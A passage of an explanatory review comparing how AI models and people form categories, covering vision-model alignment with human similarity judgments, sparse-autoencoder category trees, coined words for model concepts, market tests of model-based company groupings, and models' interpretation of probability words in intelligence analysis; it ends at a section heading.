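where p is the teacher's probability for each pair and q is the student's. Suppose the teacher gives the fox and cat 0.8 and each of the other pairs 0.1, while the student gives the fox and cat only 0.2, another pair 0.6 and the last pair 0.2. The loss is 0.86, and it falls to zero if the student adopts the teacher's probabilities. When the teacher is unsure, the student learns to be unsure too.

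To test the students, Muttenthaler and colleagues collected new odd-one-out choices from 473 people at three levels of detail. The table shows how often the models matched the majority choice. The last column shows how often one person matched the majority of the others.

| Kind of comparison | Models before | Models after | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between broad categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
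| Within one category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Across the boundary of a class | 70–94% | up to 93% | 89% |

The weakest model was barely better than chance (33%) on broad categories. Language models show almost the reverse pattern, matching people fairly well on broad groups but poorly on finer distinctions. The retrained models did better than an individual person on broad categories because the majority choice is less noisy than one person's. Classifiers that already recognised class boundaries well hardly changed.

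The retrained models were also better at several tasks that didn't involve similarity judgments. In 32 of 40 comparisons, they became more accurate at recognising a class from a single labelled picture. They also did better when the training and test pictures came from different subgroups of a category. Accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that models often misclassify. Muttenthaler and colleagues give a plausible reason for the gains. One model had placed lizards near plants and fruits with similar colours or textures, and retraining moved them towards other animals, which made a picture of a lizard a more useful example of an animal.

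Some of the gain may have come from learning from SigLIP, itself a strong model, rather than from the human choices. Where the retrained model disagreed with a comparison model without the human alignment, every participant agreed more often with the retrained one. This shows that the human data affected the similarities, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement on other tasks came from that data.

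Muttenthaler and colleagues think language models probably have similar problems with broad structure, because predicting the next word mostly means choosing between close alternatives. They tested only vision models, so the benefits may not carry over to text.

### Does being more human-like make a model better?

Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, compared 491 existing vision models with human similarity ratings. The models that agreed most with the ratings and those that agreed least both learned better from a few examples than the models in between. This held after they controlled for the models' accuracy on ImageNet.

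Their theory had predicted this U-shape. A teacher explains where a new object belongs by answering questions such as "is it closer to this or to that?", and the student disagrees with the teacher about a fraction ε of such comparisons. Each answer then carries only

C = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

bits of useful information. With 10% disagreement, C is 0.53, so the student needs about 1.9 times as many answers as one that always agrees with the teacher. With 30% disagreement it needs about 8.4 times as many, and at 50% the answers are useless. At 90%, C is 0.53 again, because the student can reverse each answer.

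This explains well why human-like models learn quickly from human labels, but it explains less well why the least human-like models, at the other end of the U, also do. For those models, the explanation requires that they disagree with people more often than they would by chance, and even the least human-like vision models probably don't. Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that similarity to people is often sufficient for learning well from little data, but not necessary.

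The models most like people also performed better on sketches, paintings and difficult natural photographs. But *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (Hoak, Li and McDaniel, 2025), which tested 118 vision models, found only a weak link between similarity to people and resistance to deliberate attacks. These attacks alter pictures in ways that people can barely see but that cause models to misclassify them. Average similarity to human behaviour explained at most 7% of the variation in resistance, and similarity to brain recordings at most 13%. Many of the behavioural measures were negatively correlated with resistance to stronger attacks. Measures of how models use texture and shape were much better predictors. An opponent could therefore still disguise a vehicle from a model that groups ordinary pictures much as people do.

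### Building a category tree into the features

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) often don't preserve the relation between a category and its members. In *TaxoSAE*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) built that relation into the training. They stacked three SAEs, one for each level of a category tree, and reserved one feature, or slot, for each category.

Training questions have labels only for the lowest level, such as *cow*. To get the next level's target, the program adds up the probabilities of each category's members. If the lowest SAE gives *cow* 0.5, *antelope* 0.1, *bat* 0.1 and *eagle* 0.3, then mammals total 0.7 and birds 0.3, so the next SAE learns to activate *mammal*. Through this training, the features come to encode that every cow is a mammal.

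Guo and colleagues tried this on GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, using one tree of animals and another of biographical relations such as father and employer. The table compares TaxoSAE with ordinary SAEs. For the ordinary SAEs, the researchers chose the feature that best singled out each category. In a swap, they replace one category with another inside the model. For example, replacing *cow* with *eagle* should make the model answer "feathers" when asked "What covers a cow's body?"

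| Test | Biography: TaxoSAE / ordinary | Animals: TaxoSAE / ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Top category identified from a question about a middle one | 92.0% / 60.7% | 86.6% / 64.7% |
| Top category identified from a question about itself | 87.8% / 63.7% | 50.6% / 43.2% |
| Successful swap at the lowest level | 84.7% / 81.8% | 43.6% / 40.5% |
| Successful swap at the middle level | 41.8% / 12.2% | 27.6% / 25.5% |

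TaxoSAE was clearly better at reading the tree, but steering improved substantially only at the middle level of the biography tree. The animal tree has two top categories, so 50.6% is no better than chance. Suppressing a category was more reliable, cutting accuracy on that category's questions to 2% or less while leaving accuracy on the others at 91% or more.

For 24 animals it hadn't seen in training, TaxoSAE identified the right middle category 64% of the time, compared with 26% for ordinary SAEs. This would be useful if it held for large category systems, because nobody would need to label every item.

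However, each tree has only 18 items at the bottom, six categories in the middle and two or three at the top. Every item also has a single parent, which wouldn't suit a company with two lines of business. Guo and colleagues taught GPT-2 the facts and the category links before training the SAEs. The results show that an SAE can recover a tree the model has just learned, but not which categories a model forms by itself or whether a large model's existing categories would fit a human tree this well.

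### The case against human-like categories

Human categories can be wrong. Sucholutsky and Griffiths imagine a 16th-century alchemist meeting a modern chemist. The two would understand each other better if they represented materials the same way, but the chemist would be foolish to adopt the alchemist's categories. Similarly, human judgments are a useful guide for models only where they reflect the world reasonably well.

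Human categories also carry prejudice. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) points out that word embeddings have reproduced gender stereotypes, and argues that representing every group's usual opinions would not remove bias from a model. Training on average judgments can also hide real disagreement, such as over whether darts is a sport. Muttenthaler and colleagues themselves say that perfect agreement with people may not be desirable.

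*A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment* (2025) argues that fitting models to observed human behaviour builds human biases into them and limits what they can discover, so developers should, where possible, explain and correct models after training instead. AlphaZero's unfamiliar chess concepts support the point about discovery, as do some market tests in which models' groupings of companies did better than official ones. But language models learn from human text, so their categories contain many human prejudices even without such fitting.

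Whether to make a model more human-like depends on the job. A model that sorts documents for people to find later should use the categories those people expect. To predict which shares will move together, it makes more sense to train a model on share prices than on people's opinions of which companies are alike.

### New words for machine concepts

A user can also learn the model's categories. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) propose inventing words for concepts that people and models don't share. They argue that people are more likely to assume a model's concept matches their own if it is called "sentiment" than if it has a new name.

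The researchers create such a word by adding a token to the model's vocabulary and adjusting only that token's embedding until prompts containing it produce the desired kind of answer. The rest of the model stays fixed, so it behaves exactly as before when a prompt doesn't contain the word. In one test, Hewitt and colleagues had Google's Gemma score its own answers, then trained a word on the difference between the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. When prompts asked for answers that were "extremely" this word, the answers scored an average of 3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not". When asked for an "extremely not" tiramisu recipe, Gemma refused, which is consistent with the low scores it gives refusals.

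Hewitt and colleagues accept that a longer description in ordinary language might work, but argue that short words are easier to use and combine. For example, people could describe a house every time they mention one, but talking about houseboats would then be much harder.

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the method on seven kinds of answer, including short, flattering and deliberately wrong ones. They measured how much of the gap between Gemma's normal answers and the training examples each word closed:

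share closed = (score with the word − normal score) / (example score − normal score)

Gemma normally wrote an average of 42.9 sentences, while the single-sentence examples averaged 1.2. The new word closed 98% of that gap, bringing Gemma's average down to about two. Across the seven kinds, the new words closed 92% of the gap on average. When the researchers asked Gemma to describe each word and used the description in the prompt instead, the descriptions closed 83%. Even the best single-word synonym closed only 39%.

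One risk of relying on a model's own translation is that a description can work well on models but mean little or nothing to a person. Gemma's synonyms for the single-sentence word included *lack*, and asking it for "a lack answer" cut its average to 15.8 sentences. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash also gave much shorter answers when asked the same way, although few people would guess that *lack* means brief.

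Retraining and translation suit different problems. If a model puts lizards with plants, retraining is better, because no user benefits from learning that category. But if a model groups a house builder with a car lender because both do worse when interest rates rise, training it to separate them by industry could discard useful information. A new word for the group would let an analyst use that information. The word would also have to be tested on analysts, by checking whether those who learn it can predict which company the model will add next. The experiments with new words mostly concerned the style of answers, so it is unclear how well new words would work for categories like this one.

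## Trading: market tests of how models group companies and news

Traders group companies mainly to work out which share prices will move together. Researchers can therefore test a model's grouping against share prices without deciding whether the human grouping is right. In these tests, groups made from text usually do about as well as official industry classifications and sometimes better. In the most direct comparison, groups made from past prices did better than both. For news, simple event categories forecast the next day's returns better than embeddings do. Some of the models' apparent skill over longer periods may come from training data that included what happened later.

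### What industry classifications are for

The US Securities and Exchange Commission uses Standard Industrial Classification (SIC) codes, while investors mostly use the Global Industry Classification Standard (GICS), which the index companies MSCI and S&P run together. According to *Is All the Information in the Price?* (Wang, Johnson and colleagues, 2025), analysts review a company's accounts, decide what its main business is and give it an eight-digit GICS code. The code places the company in one of 11 sectors, such as energy or health care, and in narrower groups within that sector.

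Investors use these groups in at least three ways. To diversify, they spread their money over several sectors so that one piece of bad news doesn't hit everything they own. To hedge, they bet against a company similar to one they have invested in, so that when something affects both, the gains and losses roughly cancel out. They usually do this by shorting, which means borrowing shares, selling them and buying them back later, at a profit if the price has fallen. In pairs trading, they look for two shares whose prices normally stay close. When a gap opens, they buy the cheaper share, short the more expensive one and wait for the gap to close.

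A company gets only one GICS code, however many businesses it runs or depends on. To find connections that these codes miss, *LLM Latent Edge Measurement* (2026) used a language model to search company filings for economic links between companies. Of the 149 links it found, 70.5% joined companies in the same GICS sector, compared with 37.3% expected by chance. The other 44 crossed sectors, including one between Microsoft and the power company Constellation Energy.

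A return is the percentage gain or loss on a share over some period. Returns make a good outside test because neither the model nor the analysts who assign the codes produce them. But they test a grouping for only one purpose. Correlations between shares also change over time, so a researcher who uses past returns to choose a grouping has to test it on later returns.

### How alike a hedge has to be

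Suppose a trader owns $1,000 of share A and shorts $1,000 of share B. Both shares have the same volatility σ, which is the standard deviation of their returns, and the returns correlate at ρ. The variance of the combined position is

σ² + σ² − 2ρσ² = 2σ²(1 − ρ)

Share A alone has a variance of σ², so shorting B lowers risk only if the correlation ρ is above 0.5. If ρ is 0.8, volatility falls to 63% of what it was, and if ρ is 0.3, it rises to 118%. A trader who picked B because its annual report reads like A's could therefore add risk while believing the position was hedged.

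A smaller short position is safer. The best size is ρ times the holding in A, but at a correlation of 0.3 even that removes only 5% of the volatility. It helps more to spread the short position over several companies, because their individual ups and downs partly cancel. If *n* equally volatile peers all correlate at ρ with A and with one another, shorting $1,000 split evenly among them lowers risk whenever

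ρ > 1 / (n + 1)

With ten peers, the correlation only has to exceed 0.09 for the hedge to reduce volatility, and at 0.3 the hedge removes 12% of it. A grouping that is too loose for picking a single hedge can therefore still be useful for picking a basket.

### Groups made from annual reports

Molinari, Shao and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Company Similarity with Sparse Autoencoders*, grouped US companies by the features that were active inside Llama 3.1 8B as it processed their annual reports. They used 27,888 reports from 1996 to 2020 and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 131,072 features. For each report, they added up each feature's activity over the whole text and compressed the totals into 4,000 numbers. They then joined the companies in a tree of links, with similar companies close together, and split the tree into groups by cutting every link longer than a chosen threshold.

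They made new groups for each year and measured how strongly monthly returns correlated among companies in the same group. They also simulated pairs trading within the groups and reported its Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above a safe interest rate, divided by the volatility of returns.

| Grouping | Average correlation within groups | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 0.359 | 12.18 |
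| SAE features, rolling threshold | 0.385 | 9.69 |
| SIC codes | 0.231 | 9.70 |
| PaLM-gecko embeddings | 0.219 | 10.57 |
| Sentence-BERT embeddings | 0.219 | 7.69 |
| BERT embeddings | 0.198 | 7.58 |
| Twelve broad SIC divisions | 0.187 | 7.58 |
| All companies together | 0.161 | none |

The SAE groups clearly contain companies whose returns are more alike than those in the SIC groups. But their average correlation of 0.359 is well below 0.5, the level above which an equal-sized short position in one equally volatile peer reduces volatility. At 0.359, that short position would raise volatility by 13%, compared with 24% at the SIC average. Shorting a basket of ten peers with the same correlations would lower it by 16% for the SAE groups and 8% for the SIC groups. Some pairs in each group surely correlate much more strongly than the average, but the trader would have to find them.

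Choosing the threshold with hindsight doesn't explain the higher correlation. Molinari and colleagues first picked the threshold that gave the highest correlations over parts of the same data. In the rolling version, they set each year's threshold using only the previous five years, and the correlation stayed high, although this average starts in 2001, so the two aren't strictly comparable.

A more serious concern is that some of the SAE features' lead over the embedding methods may come from using smaller groups. The correlation generally rose as the threshold got tighter, presumably because this leaves small groups of very close neighbours. The embedding methods had to sort the companies into only 10 to 49 groups. A fairer test would compare groups of similar size.

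The trading results are much weaker evidence. Real strategies rarely keep a Sharpe ratio above 2 or 3 for long, but even a crude grouping into twelve industry divisions reached 7.58, so the simulation probably inflates the ratio for every grouping. It left out trading costs. The researchers also excluded companies that had since been delisted, which may include the worst cases for a pairs trader, where one company fails and the price gap never closes. Before trading, they kept only pairs whose past returns correlated above 0.95, so the selection depended heavily on past prices. In the rolling version, the SAE groups had no advantage over SIC codes.

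### Groups made from prices

Molinari and colleagues didn't compare their groups with ones based on past prices, but Wang, Johnson and colleagues did so for groups based on ordinary embeddings, using S&P 500 companies from 2022 to 2024. They sorted the companies into 11 groups in four ways: by GICS sector, by how their past returns correlated, by embeddings of their press-release headlines, and at random.

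Each week they averaged the returns in each group and used a month of daily data to estimate how strongly each share followed the 11 averages. They then applied those estimates to the following week:

predicted return = a + b₁F₁ + b₂F₂ + … + b₁₁F₁₁

Here F₁ to F₁₁ are the groups' actual returns that day. This measures how much of a share's movement the groups account for. It doesn't forecast the market, because nobody knows those returns in advance.

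The best groups based on past prices had an average error of 1.963, compared with 2.301 for the best groups based on embeddings, 2.333 for GICS and 2.429 for random groups. Random groups do quite well because the average of any few dozen large companies roughly follows the whole market. Compared with random groups, GICS reduced the error by 4%, the best embedding groups by 5% and the best price groups by 19%.

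Wang, Johnson and colleagues conclude that embeddings beat GICS, but three of the seven embedding versions in their table did slightly worse, so it seems safer to call the two equal. They take the success of prices as support for the efficient-market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect all public information. A simpler reading is that recent co-movement is the best guide to next week's co-movement, which could be true even if prices left out much of that information.

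The two studies conflict less than they seem to. In both, ordinary embeddings did about as well as official codes, and only the SAE features did clearly better. Those features came from long business descriptions, whereas the second study used only press-release headlines from the preceding 1 to 24 weeks. Nobody seems to have compared SAE groups with price groups directly. Text can also be used to group newly listed companies, which have descriptions but no price history.

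### Lists of peers

A model can list each company's nearest peers instead of dividing all companies into groups. Wang, Tong and colleagues (2026) did this in *CrossAlpha* for about 3,600 companies in the United States and four Asian markets. They had GPT-4.1 summarise annual reports under ten headings, such as products and customers, and compared the embeddings of the summaries. Toyota's closest foreign peers were Tesla, Ford, General Motors and Rivian, but Oracle came fifth and Apple eighth. Uber and Lyft were also in the top 30, and only 47% of the top 30 were in Toyota's own sector. The researchers attribute this to carmakers writing more about software, data and self-driving vehicles.

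Oracle may be a sensible peer for Toyota to someone studying software in cars, but it isn't necessarily a good hedge for Toyota shares. *CrossAlpha* tests peers using returns, but doesn't test hedging. The researchers ranked Japanese shares by how well their US peers had done over the previous year, bought the top fifth and shorted the bottom fifth. After small trading costs, the strategy returned 1.2% a year with peers chosen from text and 1.1% with peers from the same GICS sector.

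The text-based ranking was more consistent from month to month. Its annualized information ratio was 0.39, against 0.18 for GICS and 0.11 for peers chosen by past returns. This ratio is the average monthly correlation between a ranking and later returns, divided by how much that correlation varied. The result is encouraging but could be luck, because over about eleven years a ratio of 0.39 corresponds to a t-statistic of roughly 1.3, and researchers usually want at least 2.

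*The Information Content of News Embeddings* (Chun He, 2026) uses Dow Jones headlines to choose each company's peers. It separates what is typical of a company's headlines from the kinds of event they report, and calls the first part firm identity. The table shows how much of the variation in three company traits the peer average explains. Beta is how strongly a share moves with the market.

| Peers chosen by | Profit relative to assets | Sales growth | Beta | Peers in the same GICS industry |
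|---|---|---|---|---|
| GICS industry | 38.3% | 7.7% | 30.8% | all |
| Firm identity, Llama-2 | 47.7% | 5.0% | 33.2% | 44.4% |
| Firm identity, RoBERTa | 32.8% | 3.9% | 18.2% | 27.1% |
| Mix of news events, Llama-2 | 44.7% | 3.8% | 18.0% | 13.3% |

More than half of Llama-2's firm-identity peers came from outside the company's GICS industry, yet they matched the company slightly better than GICS peers did on beta and much better on profitability. They were less useful for sales growth, and RoBERTa, an older model, did worse than GICS on all three traits. A model can therefore group companies differently from analysts without doing worse, but this depends on the trait and the model.

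### A company with no single peer

Some companies don't closely resemble any other. Suppose we describe companies by the shares of their news about aircraft and building controls. A company with both businesses is at (0.5, 0.5), an airline is at (1, 0), and a thermostat maker is at (0, 1). A fourth company, at (0.4, 0.2), is closer to the first than the airline or the thermostat maker is. But a basket with equal weights on the airline and the thermostat maker matches the first company exactly.

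Gawronsky and Huang (2026) built such baskets for 100 large companies in *Who Are a Firm's Economic Peers?* They represented each company by the embeddings of 128 news articles from 2018 to 2022, then found the weighted combination of other companies that best reproduced those embeddings. United Airlines was only the 51st closest company to Honeywell, an industrial company, but received the second-largest weight in its basket.

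The researchers tested the baskets on returns from January 2023 to April 2026. After accounting for six standard influences, such as the overall market and company size, they checked whether peers helped explain which shares' remaining movements went together. The score is the average logarithm of the probability density that the model gave to the actual returns. A gain of 0.0571 means the density was about 6% higher per company per day.

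| How the peers were chosen | Gain over the six influences alone |
|---|---|
| Basket that best reproduces the company's articles | 0.0571 |
| Same method, using each company's average embedding | 0.0538 |
| Companies named together in news articles | 0.0504 |
| Same industry | 0.0321 |
| Members of the best basket, equally weighted | 0.0252 |
| Closeness of each pair of companies | 0.0103 to 0.0160 |

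The same embeddings did worse than industry groups when the researchers compared companies in pairs, but much better when they built baskets. Some disappointing results for embeddings may therefore come from how people use them. But counting which companies appear together in the news did nearly as well as the best basket, and combining the two did slightly better still.

A standard method based only on past returns had a higher gain, 0.0898, but its 95% interval ran from just below zero to 0.0903. Gawronsky and Huang couldn't establish which was better. This result is less decisive for prices than the one from the S&P 500, perhaps because the method used correlations up to eight years old by the end of the test, while Wang, Johnson and colleagues updated theirs every week.

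### Alike in text, different in reaction

*Cross-Stock Predictability via LLM-Augmented Semantic Networks* (2026) points out that companies with similar filings may be competitors, business partners or makers of complementary products. If a company's drug trial succeeds, its supplier's shares may rise while its competitor's fall, but a single similarity score classes both as the company's peers.

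*Can Language Models Identify Shadow Trading Targets?* (2026) shows that such scores can be unreliable for a particular event. Shadow trading means using inside information about one company to trade the shares of another. For 30 events, the study compared a language model's similarity scores with peer companies' share moves on the announcement day. The correlation was 0.81 when AbbVie bought ImmunoGen, meaning that more similar peers tended to rise more, but −0.24 when Bristol Myers Squibb bought Karuna. Most of the drug-industry events had only five to nine peers, so many of the differences between events could be noise, which a trader using the scores would also face.

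In *CrossAlpha*, for example, Nintendo was among Nvidia's neighbours because both companies' reports discuss games and graphics chips. After news in February 2024 of strong demand for Nvidia's AI chips, Nintendo's stock fell 2.83% relative to the market during the test's one-day trading window. GPT-5, which the researchers used to filter the list of neighbours, correctly marked Nintendo as unrelated to that news.

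Across 606 other events, this filter raised the average return from the ten nearest neighbours from 0.107% to 0.157% per event. So a model that takes the particular event into account may correct some errors in a fixed similarity score. The Nintendo case is weak evidence because the event took place before GPT-5's training data ended, so the data could have included reports of it.

### Categories of news

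Traders also sort news. The data company RavenPack assigns each headline to one of several hundred event categories, such as an analyst upgrade or a share purchase by a director. Chun He forecast the next-day return after each new headline by averaging the next-day returns after earlier headlines in the same category, then compared these forecasts with those from a regression that used the headlines' embeddings.

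From 2004 to 2025, the daily rank correlation between forecasts and actual returns averaged 0.033 for the categories, 0.027 for Llama-2's embeddings and 0.024 for RoBERTa's. Correlations for daily returns are usually this small, but these are averages over thousands of days, and the differences between them are statistically significant. Even a cruder scheme, which combined 38 broad topics with ten word pairs such as "raise" and "cut", reached 0.029.

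Embeddings contain more detail than a category label, so this result needs an explanation. He shows that their advantage in predictive power is proportional to

(information gained from details of the story) − (information lost about the type of event)

A category separates upgrades from downgrades directly. An embedding also places them at different points, but the regression has to isolate that difference from thousands of numbers, most of which have nothing to do with returns.

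The categories fail where their boundaries don't match the market's reaction. RavenPack separates rising revenue, falling revenue and other revenue news, but shares fell by almost the same amount the next day after all three (0.15%, 0.14% and 0.13%). For revenue news, Llama-2's embeddings had a correlation of 0.036, compared with 0.013 for the categories. Across all news, using the categories and embeddings together gave a correlation of 0.035, higher than either alone.

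He also changed one detail at a time in more than 500,000 earnings headlines. Reversing the direction, for instance from "Beats" to "Misses", moved the forecast based on Llama-2 by about two standard deviations. Replacing the company's name with that of a similar company moved it by about 0.75, and multiplying or dividing the reported earnings by ten moved it by about 0.15. The forecast therefore depended heavily on the kind of news, somewhat on the company, and very little on the reported earnings figure.

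Trading costs cut the Sharpe ratio from 6.35 to 2.50 for the categories and from 4.97 to 1.24 for Llama-2 when the strategies traded daily and put equal amounts of money in each share. When He weighted the shares by company size, both strategies lost money after costs. This makes it harder to trust the ratios from the pairs-trading simulation, which left out trading costs.

### When a model has read the future

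A historical test can mislead if the model learned from text written after the test period. For example, a model trained in 2022 may connect a company's name in a 2010 headline with the company's later success. This is called look-ahead bias, and it makes a forecast look better than it could have been at the time.

Llama-2's training text ended in September 2022, so He compared its results before and after that date. He separated each forecast into a part based on the company's news over the past year and a part based on new information. Memory of a company should mostly affect the first part, because it doesn't depend on the day's headline. From 2004 to 2022, the first part's correlation with returns was 0.0134 for Llama-2 and 0.0068 for RoBERTa. From 2023 to 2025, Llama-2's fell to 0.0061 while RoBERTa's rose to 0.0085. The part based on new information showed no such decline.

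In the mathematical model he then built of the process, memory accounts for 62% of the predictive power of the past-news part and 70% of that of the firm-identity part. These percentages depend on his assumptions, and his model doesn't explain why Llama-2's advantage had largely disappeared by 2021, before its official cutoff. But the pattern is hard to explain if Llama-2 simply understands companies better than RoBERTa does.

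The main result about news categories held when he repeated the test with a model trained only on text published before 2000. Event categories still accounted for 82% of the forecast's predictive power. The companies that Llama-2 grouped as peers also continued to share traits in news published after its training cutoff, so memorization is probably not the main reason its groups matched GICS.

Several of the other studies are more likely to have used information that wasn't available at the time. Llama 3.1 was trained on text written after every annual report that Molinari and colleagues gave it, so some of its groups may reflect how the companies fared later. *CrossAlpha* applied links based on reports from 2024 to returns going back to 2015, and says that this isn't a simulation of real trading. Gawronsky and Huang repeated their test with a model trained on text up to 2017 and found a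 smaller gain of 0.0282. Wang, Johnson and colleagues avoided the problem by starting their test after their embedding model's training cutoff.

### Hidden concentration and wrong explanations

None of these studies observed traders using a model's groups, so the consequences for them are inferences. One is that a portfolio can be less diversified than it looks. If a trader holds equal amounts of *n* equally volatile shares that all correlate at ρ, the portfolio's volatility is

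σ √(1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ)

The volatility of a ten-share portfolio is 49% of a single share's if the shares have the average correlation of all companies in the study by Molinari and colleagues (0.161), and 65% if they have the average correlation within an SAE group (0.359). A trader who unknowingly bought all ten shares from such a group would therefore carry nearly a third more risk.

This can happen with official sectors as well as with a model's groups. A portfolio of Microsoft and Constellation Energy would look diversified under GICS, although both companies could suffer if spending on data centres fell. A model that grouped companies by their descriptions could separate a house builder from a car lender, although both are sensitive to interest rates. Comparing the two groupings would reveal some of these cases, and checking recent return correlations would probably reveal more.

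Another risk is that the explanation for a group doesn't match the features that produced it. Molinari and colleagues set each feature to zero to measure how much it affected the distances between companies in a group, then counted how many features were needed to account for half of the total effect. The median group needed about 6,500 of the 131,072 features (5%), or about 1,300 (1%) in the rolling version. They call this sparse, but no trader could read through a list that long. A label such as "regional banks" might describe the group well and still leave out the features that decided which companies were just inside it.

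Descriptions of individual features are also imperfect. Molinari and colleagues had Gemini 2 Flash describe each feature and then predict from that description where the feature would be active. Its predictions were correct 80% of the time for features that mattered to the most groups and 62% for the average feature, compared with 51% for random descriptions.

The same problem could affect news. A chatbot asked to explain a bearish forecast might cite the low earnings figure when the forecast came from the word "Misses". A trader can test such explanations by changing the text, as He did with headlines. For Toyota, the trader would remove the passages about software from the summary of its report and check whether Oracle is still a close peer.

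### Many firms using one model

If many firms use the same model, they may group companies the same way, choose the same hedges and hold similar portfolios. When one firm has to sell, the prices of the shared holdings fall, and the losses may force others to sell too. If firms have all shorted the same supposed peer, closing those positions together would push its price up. This is again an inference, since nobody seems to have measured how much trading depends on a shared grouping.

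Regulators have similar concerns about AI in general. In April 2025, the Bank of England warned in *Financial Stability in Focus* that AI-based trading strategies could lead firms to act in increasingly correlated ways. The European Systemic Risk Board (2025) lists the widespread use of similar models as a possible source of "correlated exposures and amplified market reactions". Canadian securities regulators warned that reliance on a few models could affect volatility and how easily people can trade, according to Lexpert's *Rising AI use may impact financial stability*.

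In 2026 the Bank of England began to study the problem more directly. In the *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026*, the Committee described the risks from AI as likely to grow, "potentially rapidly", and asked for more work on AI agents in payments and financial markets. In April, Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reported that the Bank was working with authorities in other countries on how such agents might affect trading, and that the tests would focus on herding.

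Herding may depend on the kind of AI. In simulations that Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues ran for the European Central Bank (*Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, 2026), programs that learned by trial and error coordinated closely and were prone to something like a bank run. Language models were less prone to runs, but their behaviour was varied and hard to predict.

However, two trading programs could sell at different times and still use the same list of peer companies, particularly if their owners bought it from one supplier. Firms that use different models may be safer, because models agree much less about an item's closest neighbours than about broad groups. A regulator could check for shared groupings fairly cheaply by having the models that firms use list the peers of the same few hundred companies, then measuring how much the lists overlap.

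## Military decision support: probability words, crisis simulations and targeting

A trader can check a model's groups against next month's share prices, but military staff seldom get such a clear answer, because an attack that never came may have been deterred or never planned. Military work also depends on categories. Analysts describe a possible attack with a word such as "likely", planners judge which responses would count as escalation, and commanders decide whether they may lawfully attack a person or building. Researchers have compared models with people most carefully on probability words. The evidence on escalation comes mainly from simulated crises, often without human players, and there is very little on targeting.

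### What "likely" means to analysts

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees US intelligence agencies, sets an official scale for these words. Its *Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), requires analysts to use one of two sets of terms.

| Term | Alternative | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
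| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

Analysts who mix the two sets must note that the terms mean the same thing. They also must not state the likelihood of an event in the same sentence as a confidence level, such as "high confidence", which concerns the evidence and reasoning behind the judgment.

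The scale leaves out "possible", which seems sensible. The CIA's *Def of Estimative Expressions* describes a survey of 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers. They agreed fairly well on what "likely" and "probable" mean, but not on "possible", "might" or "we believe". The policy officers consistently gave the words lower probabilities than the analysts did. An analyst and the official who reads the report may therefore interpret the same word differently even when no model is involved.

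### What the words mean to models

Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, gave people and ten models statements such as "Maria believes it is likely that her boss has two pets" and asked for a number showing how likely Maria thought it was. They scored each answer by the share of people who had given the same number, so if 20% of people read "likely" as 70, an answer of 70 scored 0.2. Seven of the ten models gave broadly human-like answers.

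The researchers then used statements that people and models could check from memory, such as ones about the capital of Peru. Whether the statement was true affected the models' numbers much more than people's, although the question was still about the speaker's belief. In another example, ChatGPT wrote headlines for two passages that both called a finding "probable". It wrote that scientists "conclude" that humans cause climate change, but that a study "suggests" a "possible" link between vaccines and autism.

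ChatGPT was right to treat a link between vaccines and autism as unlikely, but the same tendency could be harmful in an intelligence summary. If a source reports something that contradicts what the model learned in training, the model could change "probable" to "possible", and the reader would get the model's estimate of the claim's likelihood instead of the source's.

Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024), in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, compared the probabilities that models and 123 surveyed people assigned to 17 words and phrases. GPT-4's probabilities differed significantly from people's on 12 of them. The medians were 15 percentage points apart for "likely" and 10 apart for "unlikely", but the same for "almost certain" and "about even". For "we doubt", GPT-4's median differed by 40 points between English and Chinese prompts, which would matter to anyone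 using a model to assess foreign-language reports.

Newer models still generally assign higher probabilities to these words than people do. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 11 expressions and compared them with averages from 20 earlier human studies. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people and gave almost exactly the expected numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". For the others, their numbers were generally higher than people's. The gap may be slightly larger for negative words such as "unlikely", but the evidence for that is weak.

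The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 among the models and 37 among people. But people split into two groups, one close to zero and the other close to 50, so an average of 37 describes hardly anyone. The models may just read the word as the second group does. Duan, Liu and colleagues also found that models often attach less uncertainty to "possible" than people do (*"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, 2026).

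The bias causes errors both when a model writes and when it reads. Suppose a model uses "unlikely" for a probability of 30%, while an officer uses it for 20%. When the officer reads the model's "unlikely", he or she underestimates the danger. When the model reads the officer's, it overestimates the probability the officer meant.

Petridis and colleagues also tested whether models were consistent with themselves. They gave each model a number, asked for a word that described it, and later asked what number the word stood for. GPT-5.5 was off by 4.5 points on average. GPT-5.4 nano was off by 26.8 points and Llama 3 8B by 27.7, both worse than always answering 50, which would be off by 25.

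Some loss is unavoidable when a few words have to cover the whole range. In a band that is *w* points wide, a probability is on average *w*/4 from the middle. If an analyst's probabilities were spread evenly from 1% to 99% and readers always assumed the middle of the band, the average error under ICD 203 would be

(4² + 15² + 25² + 10² + 25² + 15² + 4²) / (4 × 98) ≈ 4.7 points

So GPT-5.5 loses about as much as the official scale would, but the two small models lose far more. This could matter in the field, because a small open model such as Llama 3 8B can run on a laptop without a network connection.

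### Two readings on opposite sides of a threshold

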